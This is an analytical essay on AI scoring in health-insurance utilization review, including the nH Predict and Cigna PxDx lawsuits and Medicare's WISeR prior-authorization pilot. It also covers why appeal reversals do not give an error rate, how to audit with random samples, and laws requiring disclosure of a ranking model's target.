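Insurers also score requests for payment. The score can affect whether a clinician examines a request, how quickly the insurer approves it and how long the insurer keeps paying for care. The process of checking these requests, which insurers call utilization review, includes prior authorization before treatment, concurrent review of whether a patient still needs ongoing care, and decisions on claims afterwards. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by state insurance regulators in which 37 percent of large health insurers reported using AI for prior authorization and 44 percent for deciding claims.

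Insurers approve most requests, so software can save time by approving the clear cases at once and leaving the rest to clinicians. Suppose a model estimates the chance that each request meets the coverage rules, and the insurer automatically approves everything above 95 percent. The other requests wait in a queue. One is for a $400 injection with a 50 percent chance of not meeting the rules, so the expected saving from checking it is $200. Another is for a $20,000 wound treatment with a 6 percent chance of not meeting them, so the expected saving is $1,200. An insurer that wants to find improper requests would check the injection first, while one that wants to save money would start with the wound treatment, which is probably justified. Neither order depends on how much a delay would harm the patient.

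The clinician's check can be very brief. Plaintiffs suing Cigna allege that a system called PxDx let the insurer's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one claim per second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to approve a class of 3 million members.

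### A forecast with a staff target

nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, forecasts how many days of care a patient will need after a hospital stay by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. It does not rank patients, but its forecast becomes a cut-off if the insurer stops paying when the predicted days run out.

A lawsuit filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth used the tool in this way. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the forecast, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

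UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions, and that those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. This could be formally true even if the allegation about staff is correct. If employees get into trouble for departing from the tool's forecast, the forecast can determine when stays end even though the tool has no authority to end them.

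The alleged figure is an operating target, separate from the length of stay the model predicts. For a 20-day forecast, 1 percent is about five hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. A case manager with ten such patients would have 200 forecast days and two days of leeway. If one patient needed ten extra days, the other nine would have to give up eight days in total to meet the target, whatever their doctors advised.

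Enforcing a forecast also changes the data used to judge it. Suppose half the patients with a 20-day forecast need 14 days and the other half need 26, so the forecast is right on average. If the insurer ends every stay by day 20, the recorded average falls to 17 days, because the first half still leave after 14. A model retrained on those records will forecast 17 days, and if the insurer enforces that too, the next model will forecast 15.5. The forecasts approach 14 days even though patients need as much care as before.

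An auditor should therefore compare stays with forecasts before and after the staff target began. If the share of stays ending within a day of the forecast jumped from 20 to 60 percent with no change in the model, staff had started to follow the forecast, which had not become more accurate. Readmissions and deaths after discharge would help show whether the shorter stays harmed patients.

The court has not decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let the breach-of-contract claims proceed, ruling that federal law did not bar them. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information on how nH Predict was built, whether the company designed the tool to replace doctors and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth. By autumn 2026, the case was moving towards a decision on whether the plaintiffs can represent a wider class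 of members.

### How Medicare pays WISeR's contractors

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026, CMS began testing it on 13 kinds of service in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), will run until the end of 2031. In each state, one company uses AI and clinicians to review requests. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or provide the service first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

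For the pilot, CMS chose services it considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as epidural steroid injections, nerve-stimulator implants and skin substitutes, which doctors use on wounds. According to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, the health department's inspector general warned that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700 percent in two years. Abe Sutton, director of the CMS centre running the pilot, said it aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. Some private plans using similar technology reported almost instant approvals for services with very clear criteria, according to CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025).

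The case for closer checks is strongest for skin substitutes, which made up $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on WISeR services in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. But average spending per skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, and reviewing whether patients need the treatment does not lower its price.

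The contractors earn money from denials. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the payment for each qualifying denial of a prior authorization request at

B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × m.

B is Medicare's average spending on the service in that area. The discount, d, is the share of claims that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, so contractors are not paid for savings that predate them. The quality multiplier, m, is 100, 95 or 90 percent. Some earlier accounts, including a law firm's article on Mondaq, put the contractors' share at up to 20 percent rather than 25.

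If B is $2,000 and d is 10 percent, a denial earns the contractor $450 with the best quality score and $405 with the worst. An approval earns nothing. A contractor could therefore make up for the worst quality score with 11 percent more qualifying denials.

A contractor gets no payment if a doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and the contractor approves it, or if Medicare pays the claim after an appeal. CMS takes back any payment it has already made. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that this rewards getting the decision right the first time, since contractors receive only one payment per patient and service and bear the cost of every resubmission.

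This argument depends on how often doctors challenge wrong denials. Suppose each resubmission costs the contractor $40 and every challenge succeeds on the first attempt. If doctors challenge 80 percent of wrong denials, the contractor earns an average of 0.2 × $450 − 0.8 × $40 = $58 for each wrong denial, before the cost of the first review and any penalties. It would lose money on wrong denials only if doctors challenged more than about 92 percent of them.

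CMS has other safeguards. A licensed clinician must review a request before the contractor can deny it, and doctors can resubmit as often as they like and discuss the case with a clinician. CMS also says it will audit the contractors regularly, and it can withhold payment or remove a contractor from the pilot. If the audits can detect wrong denials, the threat of removal may deter them more than a 10 percent cut in pay.

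The pilot also exempts doctors who submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and have at least 90 percent approved. A doctor with ten requests can therefore qualify with one denial but not two. The contractor that decides the requests earns nothing from exempt doctors, so an auditor should look closely at denials that kept doctors just below the threshold.

### WISeR's first six months

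Early approval rates were low. Officials in Texas estimated that the contractor there approved 62 percent of requests on the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington, approved 47 percent through 30 March, HEALTH CARE un-covered reported from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. The records also show that Virtix denied more requests than it approved, and that two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months.

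Mondaq reports that EFF's complaint contrasted the Texas figure with an approval rate of about 92 percent in Medicare Advantage. This comparison does not prove that the contractors deny too much, because the private plans' figure covers many kinds of care, while CMS picked WISeR's services for suspected overuse. Early figures from Ohio would also be hard to interpret, because Innovaccer, the contractor there, told CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready.

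The evidence of delay is clearer because the pilot sets a deadline for decisions. Contractors normally have three days to decide, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. The released records show many late decisions, including one request that went unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio described patients waiting in pain for procedures. In their survey responses, some blamed missing tracking numbers, which the Medicare claims system has to generate. An auditor who timed only the contractor's software would miss that part of the wait.

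CMS ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the time limit, according to *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Parker Poe. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that CMS sent requests for information or corrective plans to at least four of the six contractors in the first three months. Virtix's main business is coding diagnoses for Medicare Advantage insurers' risk adjustment, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. The article also says that more than 60 members of Congress have asked CMS to end the pilot by 31 December 2026.

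Use of the services that need approval under WISeR has fallen. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a research letter in which Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. From January to June, epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent and the other covered services by 19.5 percent, relative to their earlier level. TechTarget notes that the researchers found no significant change in services that did not need approval, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall.

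Neprash said they cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may only be delayed, in which case use would partly recover once the backlogs cleared. Lower use is therefore only a proxy for less waste. The distinction will matter more if CMS extends the pilot to urgent care. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions.

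### Why reversals on appeal do not give an error rate

The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90 percent of the appealed denials were reversed. At those rates, patients would have appealed 20 out of 10,000 denials and won 18, and nobody has rechecked the other 9,980. The 90 percent figure, which many people have called an error rate, covers only the denials that patients appealed.

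If the appeal decisions were correct, at least 18 of the 10,000 denials were wrong, or 0.18 percent. All 9,980 others could have been wrong too, which gives a maximum of 9,998, or 99.98 percent. In general, if patients appeal a share a of denials and win a share r of their appeals, the proportion of wrong denials lies between

a × r and a × r + (1 − a).

The width of this range is the share of denials that nobody appealed. The table applies the formula to the lawsuit and to two sets of Medicare Advantage figures.

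| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All services, 2023 | 12% | 82% | 9.8% | 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |

The last row comes from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). It covers requests for short-term nursing or therapy after a hospital stay, at 19 companies with about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members. The companies denied 12 percent of these requests. NaviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14 percent of those, and insurers reversed 97 percent of its denials that patients appealed. The inspector general concluded that some patients had initially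 been refused care they needed. The bounds support this, because at least one denial in six was wrong if the appeal decisions were right.

Economists call this a selective-labels problem, because the correct answer is known only for selected cases. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy measured only on those cases can be misleading. Auditors can get a single figure instead of a range by assuming that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those with known outcomes are no different from the rest. That assumption is doubtful for appeals, because doctors are more likely to help when they think the case is strong.

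If patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, the reversal rate is too high an estimate for all denials, and the true share for nursing facilities lies between 17 and 95 percent. However, a very ill patient with no family nearby may have a strong case and still not appeal. Reversals can also depend on new documents, so a reversed denial may have been correct on the evidence the insurer had at the time.

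Comparing reversal rates between services can also mislead. HHS OIG's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers longer and more intensive hospital care. Insurers denied 65 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. They reversed only 36 percent of the denials that were appealed, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA). If the denials nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would be about 23 wrong denials per 100 requests for long-term care hospitals and 11 for nursing facilities, even though the reversal rate was much higher for nursing facilities.

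### Reviewing a random sample

An auditor can estimate the error rate by having independent clinicians review a random sample of decisions:

1. Draw separate random samples of denials and approvals. For concurrent review, include stays the insurer ended early.
2. Remove the original decision, the model's score and any appeal result from each file.
3. Have two clinicians from the relevant specialty, with no financial tie to the insurer or the provider, apply the coverage rules separately. A third settles disagreements.
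4. Record whether the decision was right on the documents available at the time, then obtain any missing records and judge whether the patient qualified.
5. Scale the results up to the full numbers of denials and approvals.

Suppose an insurer approves 88,000 requests and denies 12,000, and the clinicians review 400 of each. They find that 120 of the denials were wrong, or 30 percent, give or take about 4.5 percentage points. That is a range of about 9 points, compared with 82 points from the appeal figures for nursing facilities. They also find that 20 of the approvals were wrong, or 5 percent. Applied to all 100,000 requests, these rates give about 3,600 wrong denials and 4,400 wrong approvals. The insurer could truthfully say that it decided 92 percent of requests correctly, although three in ten denials were wrong.

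The review has to include approvals, because an insurer could avoid all wrong denials by approving everything. If a regulator knows the rates of both wrong denials and wrong approvals, it can decide how many unnecessary treatments it would accept to prevent one wrong denial. The auditor should also report results separately for groups that may fare worse. The inspector general found that insurers denied 40 percent of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent from everyone else. The gap is a good reason to sample more of the residents' files, but it does not show how many of the denials were wrong.

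The clinicians will make mistakes too. If they miss 10 percent of the errors and wrongly flag 10 percent of the correct decisions, a true error rate of 25 percent will appear to be 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30 percent. The auditor can estimate how often the clinicians are wrong by having a second panel review some of the files.

A random sample can show how many decisions were wrong, but not whether the software influenced them. To test this, the insurer could hide the model's recommendation from clinicians in a random half of new cases. If clinicians deny 20 percent of requests when they see the recommendation and 12 percent when they do not, the recommendation is affecting their decisions. The order in which files arrive can also reveal the recommendation. Cohere Health, the Texas contractor, says it uses its technology to automate approvals and never to deny care. But if clinicians receive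 only the files that the software did not approve, they know its recommendation in every case, so the experiment should include some files that the software would have approved.

In WISeR, a sample of files would also miss patients whose doctors stopped asking for approval. An auditor could look for these patients by comparing people with the same diagnoses in pilot and non-pilot states, and checking whether those who went without treatment had more pain, emergency visits or opioid use.

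### Models trained on past denials

An insurer has millions of past decisions, which makes them convenient training data. Training a model on them is another case of label choice bias, because the model learns to predict what the insurer would have decided rather than whether a request meets the coverage rules.

Suppose an insurer received 100 requests from nursing-home residents and denied 40, half of them wrongly. If the insurer tests models on these records, a model that reproduces every past decision, including the 20 wrong denials, scores 100 percent, while one that follows the rules perfectly scores only 80 percent. The insurer would choose the first model, and testing on more records like these would not change the result.

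Adding appeal results to the training data corrects only some of the labels. If patients successfully appeal 18 percent of wrong denials, about 16 of every 20 are still labelled as correct decisions. The patients least able to appeal would then have the least accurate labels.

Mello and colleagues warn that models trained on past decisions can reinforce bad patterns of denial. They also worry about tools that predict whether an appeal will succeed. If an insurer has usually rejected appeals for a treatment, such a tool will predict that new appeals will fail, which gives the insurer a reason to keep denying the treatment. A model trained on decisions made under an old coverage rule may also keep applying it after the rule changes.

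They nevertheless see benefits in AI for utilization review. It could approve straightforward requests immediately, help doctors' staff find missing documents before submitting a request, and draft appeals. Few patients appeal, partly because denial letters are hard to understand, so clearer letters and easier appeals could correct more mistakes. Patients and regulators would also learn more about the error rate, since each additional appeal narrows its possible range.

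Mello and colleagues acknowledge that there is little concrete evidence of how well these tools work in practice. Their assessments at Stanford's hospitals found that some administrative staff who prepared insurance requests had a very limited understanding of generative AI. They also report that many insurers do not document their models' accuracy or test for bias, and that one large insurer had 1,000 uses for AI, too many to oversee properly.

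Mello and colleagues recommend the closest scrutiny for tools that might wrongly suggest that a request does not qualify. Insurers should have to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses complex ones without an AI-written summary or recommendation. Mello and colleagues accept that this would reduce the time insurers save. Under this rule, a model trained on past denials can still send some patients' requests to the slow queue more often than others'.

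An insurer can measure that risk by testing the model against the independent clinicians' judgements instead of the insurer's own past decisions. A few hundred reviewed files are enough for a useful test but usually too few to train a new model, so the insurer would have to keep adding files every year.

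## Laws that require a ranking target to be disclosed or tested

Few laws on ranking systems require the owner to state what the software optimises, and fewer require a test of whether that serves the intended goal. Most deal with the systems' inputs, their accuracy, differences between groups or who makes the final decision. An insurer that tests its model against independent clinicians usually does so by choice. The table compares nine sets of rules as of early December 2026.

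| Rules | Must the owner state the target? | Must anyone test it against the intended goal? | Who gets access? | What can follow a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | No, only the main ranking criteria | No, though yearly audits check the largest platforms' other duties | Auditors, regulators and approved researchers | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU consumer and platform law | No, only the main ranking criteria and the role of payment | No | Shoppers and sellers, who get a description | Fines and court orders |
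| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Yes, in a technical file | Partly, and the developer does the test | Regulators, on request | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Medicare Advantage coverage rules | No | No | CMS | Fines or a ban on enrolling new members |
| US health anti-discrimination rule | No | No, only for discrimination | The health department, when it investigates | Corrective action or loss of federal money |
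| US clinical-software rule (until 28 December 2026) | Nearly: the output and the intended use | No, though developers must describe their own validation | Hospitals and clinicians who use the software | Loss of certification |
| Colorado insurance law | Partly, in an inventory of models | No, only for unfair discrimination | The state insurance division | Penalties under insurance law |
| California coverage-review law | No | Partly, through reviews of accuracy and outcomes | State regulators | Penalties |
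| State regulators' model bulletin | No | Partly, through the insurer's own validation | State examiners | Action under existing insurance law |

### European rules on platforms and comparison sites

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms that publish material supplied by their users, such as video and shopping sites. If a platform recommends or ranks this material, its terms and conditions must state the "main parameters", meaning the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. These are mostly inputs, so a video site can truthfully list a person's viewing history and a video's popularity without mentioning that its software combines them to maximise watch time.

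Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a ranking that does not use profiling, and assess each year the risks their systems pose, including risks to public health. Each company pays independent auditors to check every year whether it has met these duties. An auditor could criticise a search engine for ignoring the danger of false medical advice, but does not have to find out what the search engine's ranking maximises.

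Approved researchers can also demand internal data to study the risks. Under European Commission rules that took effect in October 2025, they may request, for example, the results of tests on new features. These results could reveal the measure that managers use to approve new versions. A company can ask to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

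Consumer law applies to much smaller sites. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a site where people search offers from several sellers must explain the main parameters of its ranking and their relative importance. It must also clearly disclose any payment for a higher position. The Platform-to-Business Regulation requires similar disclosure to the sellers, though the Commission proposed repealing it in November 2025. A site that ranks insurance plans by expected commission would therefore have to mention commission, but it would not have to publish the exact weight or check whether buyers end up with suitable plans.

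### The AI Act's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an audit of the ranking target. Its list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, emergency patient triage, and public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for services such as health care. The insurance entry does not cover how comparison sites rank plans or how private insurers check claims.

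The developer of a listed system must keep a technical file that includes "what the system is designed to optimise for". The developer must also record what the data are supposed to measure, and test the system using metrics that suit its intended purpose. For a triage model trained on past nurses' decisions, the developer could record that those decisions stand in for medical urgency, then compare the model's ranking with the patients' outcomes.

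The developer defines the intended purpose. If it documents the purpose as "to predict the triage level a nurse would assign", a model that copies nurses accurately meets that purpose by definition. For most listed uses, the developer also carries out the conformity assessment, so an outsider may never question the wording.

These duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a change-by-change summary, the amendment did not roll back any duty already in force. Systems launched before the new date remain exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for public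 authorities, which have a later deadline. The delay therefore gives insurers more time to launch exempt systems.

The amendment could also help auditors. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a wider legal basis for processing sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An auditor needs such data to compare how ill two ethnic groups are at equal scores. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI.

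### US federal rules

Medicare Advantage insurers may use algorithms to help decide coverage, but they must base each decision on the patient's own circumstances. CMS adopted the underlying rule in 2023. In a February 2024 memo, it explained that an insurer cannot end a nursing-facility stay solely because an algorithm predicted a shorter one. A suitably qualified clinician must also review any denial that is based on medical necessity.

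These rules control how an insurer uses a forecast but let it choose what the model predicts. CMS proposed further safeguards for AI in late 2024 but left them out of its final rule in April 2025. Since March 2026, insurers have also had to publish how often they deny requests and how often they reverse denials on appeal. As the nursing-facility figures showed, reversals alone narrow the true error rate only to a very wide range.

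Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper triage flowcharts and tools that analyse medical necessity, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. Hospitals and insurers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

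This search checks a tool's inputs, so it can miss label choice bias, which comes from the tool's target. The search would find the care-management score because the score used age and sex, although its best-known problem concerned race, which it did not use. A cost model that used none of the listed inputs could produce the same racial gap without appearing on the hospital's list. The general ban would still apply, but the hospital would need another way to discover the problem.

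The rule is still in force. In June, the federal health department announced that a court had struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity and that the core protections remained (HHS, 2026). Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology has pointed to changing policy priorities, a reorganisation of the department and the removal of compliance material from the department's website.

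The US rule that comes closest to requiring disclosure of a ranking target is about to end. ONC (2024), the federal office that oversees certification of electronic health record software, revised its requirements for tools that support clinical decisions. Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, such as who paid for it and how the developer validated it (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). The 31 facts also include the tool's purpose and a description of the value it outputs, according to documentation from the software vendor Health Samurai (*Source attributes*).

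A hospital could compare a tool's stated target, such as "predicted cost next year", with its purpose, such as "find patients who need extra help", and notice the mismatch. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* recommends the same comparison of actual and ideal targets. However, no one was required to make the comparison, and a developer could describe the target as vaguely as "risk score".

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) repealed these duties in October 2026, effective 28 December. Developers also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification. They may still have obligations under customer contracts, anti-discrimination law and, for some tools, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. A hospital that wants to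 know a tool's target will generally have to ask for it in the purchase contract.

### State insurance rules

A 2021 Colorado law bans insurers from unfairly discriminating through their use of outside consumer data, such as credit scores or shopping habits, or models that use such data. A regulation requires insurers to keep an inventory of these models, their purposes and their outputs, and to report to the state. The regulation has applied to life insurers since 2023 and to health and car insurers since October 2025. The law does not cover models that use only an insurer's own claims data.

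Colorado's definition of unfair discrimination also depends on cost. A worse outcome for one group is unfair only if it goes beyond a reasonable correlation with the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs. This resembles the cost test that the care-management score nearly passed. An insurer could therefore meet the standard with a model that reproduces unequal spending on equally ill people.

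Colorado has also drafted statistical tests for life insurers. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that the state has yet to adopt implementing rules. This presumably refers to the tests, since the regulation on inventories is already in force.

California's law, in force since January 2025, covers AI that health insurers use to review whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed clinician may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and the software may not base its determination solely on data about groups of people. Insurers must periodically review the software's performance and outcomes to improve its accuracy, and must let state regulators inspect it. The law does not define accuracy, so an insurer could measure it by how often the software matches the insurer's own past decisions, including wrong ones. The law generally does not apply to Medicare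 Advantage plans, because federal rules override most state regulation of them.

Elsewhere, states rely mainly on a model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of state insurance regulators. The bulletin explains how existing law applies to AI. Under it, regulators expect insurers to have a written programme for governing their use of AI, test for errors and bias, and keep records for examiners. About half the states have adopted it, according to Mondaq. Since March 2026, twelve states have been testing a set of questions for examiners, which the NAIC has renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement.

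According to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), the latest draft drops a question about testing for "proxy relationships" after industry groups opposed it. In insurance regulation, a proxy usually means an input that stands in for a trait such as race, so even the old question would not have covered the target. The draft also adds useful questions about whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who developed it, and about how insurers monitor models from other companies.

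Examiners would also consider whether human reviewers have real authority to overrule the software, and how often they do. Very few overrides could point to a staff target like the one alleged for nH Predict. However, regulators could exclude fixed formulas and other simple models on the grounds that they already see them in insurers' price filings. A formula that ranks claims for review would not normally appear in a price filing, so an examiner who applied this exemption broadly could miss it. The working group planned to present the draft for adoption at the NAIC's meeting in mid-November.

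In December, Connecticut's insurance department proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). The proposal would also require insurers to have a way to stop AI from taking unauthorised actions.

Federal efforts to limit state AI laws have so far left these rules in place. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft legislation that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Mondaq expects no quick progress on the competing bills in Congress. Under the McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945, a general federal statute does not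 usually displace state insurance rules, though Congress could still override them with a law that specifically concerns insurance.

### Passing every test with the wrong target

Suppose an insurer wants its nurses to help members who have poorly controlled diabetes. Its vendor is paid for each completed enrolment call, so the vendor's engineers train a model to predict which members will complete one. The insurer has 1,000 members in each of two racial groups, and 100 people in each group have poorly controlled diabetes. The nurses call the 100 highest-scoring members of each group.

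| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members called | 100 | 100 |
| Calls the model expected them to complete | 80 | 80 |
| Calls they completed | 80 | 80 |
| Members called who have poorly controlled diabetes | 5 | 5 |
| Number a lottery would find on average | 10 | 10 |

The model is accurate and treats the two groups alike, but it finds half as many of the intended patients as random selection would, perhaps because people in poor health are harder to reach by phone. Comparing the groups' illness at equal scores exposed the flaw in the care-management score, but it might show no difference here because the target is equally bad for both groups. To detect the problem, an auditor would have to check whether illness rises with the score at all.

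Few of the laws in the table would require this check. The programme does not price insurance or decide coverage, so the AI Act's insurance entry and the Medicare Advantage rules do not apply. The federal anti-discrimination rule does apply, but a comparison by race would reveal nothing. A lawyer could argue that the score discriminates against disabled people, but someone would first have to notice that the score was missing people with diabetes. If the model came with certified hospital software, a clear description of its output under the rule that ends in December might have prompted someone to check.

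Laws that require tests for bias often leave the method open. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) studied which faults in training data most deserve attention. Using seven public datasets, they removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people caused less discrimination than researchers usually assume. Wrong labels did far more damage when the inputs also revealed who belonged to the group.

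This suggests that an insurer which only makes its training data more representative may be fixing the smaller problem. The experiment had correct labels to test against, which an insurer may lack. Its incorrect labels were also wrong for one group, so its measures of discrimination might not detect a target that is wrong for everyone, as in the diabetes example.

### The case for compulsory disclosure

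A model's developer knows what it predicts and can usually name the target in a sentence, while an outsider may need months of testing to make a good guess. If the law requires a public statement, the developer writes a single one that every customer can read. When disclosure depends on contracts, each hospital has to know what to ask and have enough bargaining power to get an answer, which favours large hospitals over small clinics.

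ONC's main argument for repeal was that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions while treating patients. Nonalgorithmic accepts this but argues that clinicians were never the main readers. Hospital committees that buy and monitor software could use the descriptions to compare a vendor's promises with the tool's later performance. Most commenters opposed the proposed repeal, and some made this point. Clinicians' infrequent use is therefore poor evidence of the descriptions' value, just as a drug's trial data is useful to regulators and doctors even though few patients read it.

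It is hard to judge how much developers spent on describing their models. The health department estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion, but that figure includes savings from removing 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, most of which have nothing to do with AI. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) notes that ONC expects developers to invest their savings in new technology rather than cut prices. Hospitals that want the same information will have to pay for negotiations or do without it.

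### Trade secrets, gaming and vague answers

A company may have spent years choosing its inputs and weights, and a competitor could copy them if the law made them public. The target is usually less sensitive. The vendor in the *Playbook*'s example had already advertised that its software predicted medical costs. If an auditor also needs the formula, a regulator can examine it in confidence, as the Australian court did with Trivago's.

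The risk of gaming is a better reason to withhold details. Suppose an insurer ranks clinics with a score meant to reflect how well they prevent strokes. Each logged phone call to a patient adds 3 points, and each patient whose blood pressure comes under control adds 10. For $1,000, a clinic can log ten calls or bring one patient's blood pressure under control. A clinic that knows the weights will log the calls and gain 30 points instead of 10. If it knows only that the insurer wants to prevent strokes, it can't tell that calls earn more points for the same money.

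Some targets are easy to manipulate once they are known. A website that learns that a search engine maximises clicks can write more sensational titles without knowing the rest of the formula. Keeping such a target secret favours large companies, which have the data to work it out anyway. If publishing a target would make it useless, the owner probably needs a better target or regular checks on the people being scored.

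The European Union's Platform-to-Business Regulation requires sites to explain their main ranking parameters, but lets them withhold their algorithms and any details that would, with reasonable certainty, let someone manipulate search results to deceive or harm consumers. The same approach could work for ranking targets. The public would learn which quantity a system predicts or maximises, over what period, and whether payment affects the order. Regulators and auditors would also get the weights, the code and the tests that managers used to approve new versions.

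A legal duty to disclose a ranking target can still produce useless answers. A plan site could say that it shows "the most relevant plans", which may be true of any ranking. Asking for the exact rule used to assign the training labels would make evasion harder, but it would work only if a regulator checked some of the answers against the code.

Owners may also avoid examining their targets for fear of what they might find. An insurer that documents how cost understates some members' needs creates evidence for a future lawsuit. In November, officials on President Trump's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage AI disclosure (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). Some protection makes sense for a company that finds a mismatch, reports it and corrects it within a fixed time. If the protection also covered companies that reported a mismatch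 but didn't correct it, patients would lose a way to get compensation and those companies would have little reason to change their rankings.

A duty that covers only software would miss much of what determines a recommendation. In the US broker case, the alleged payments and sales quotas mostly affected human agents. A broker could accurately disclose that its website sorts plans by yearly cost while paying its agents more to sell one insurer's plans. A disclosure law would therefore have to cover operating targets too.
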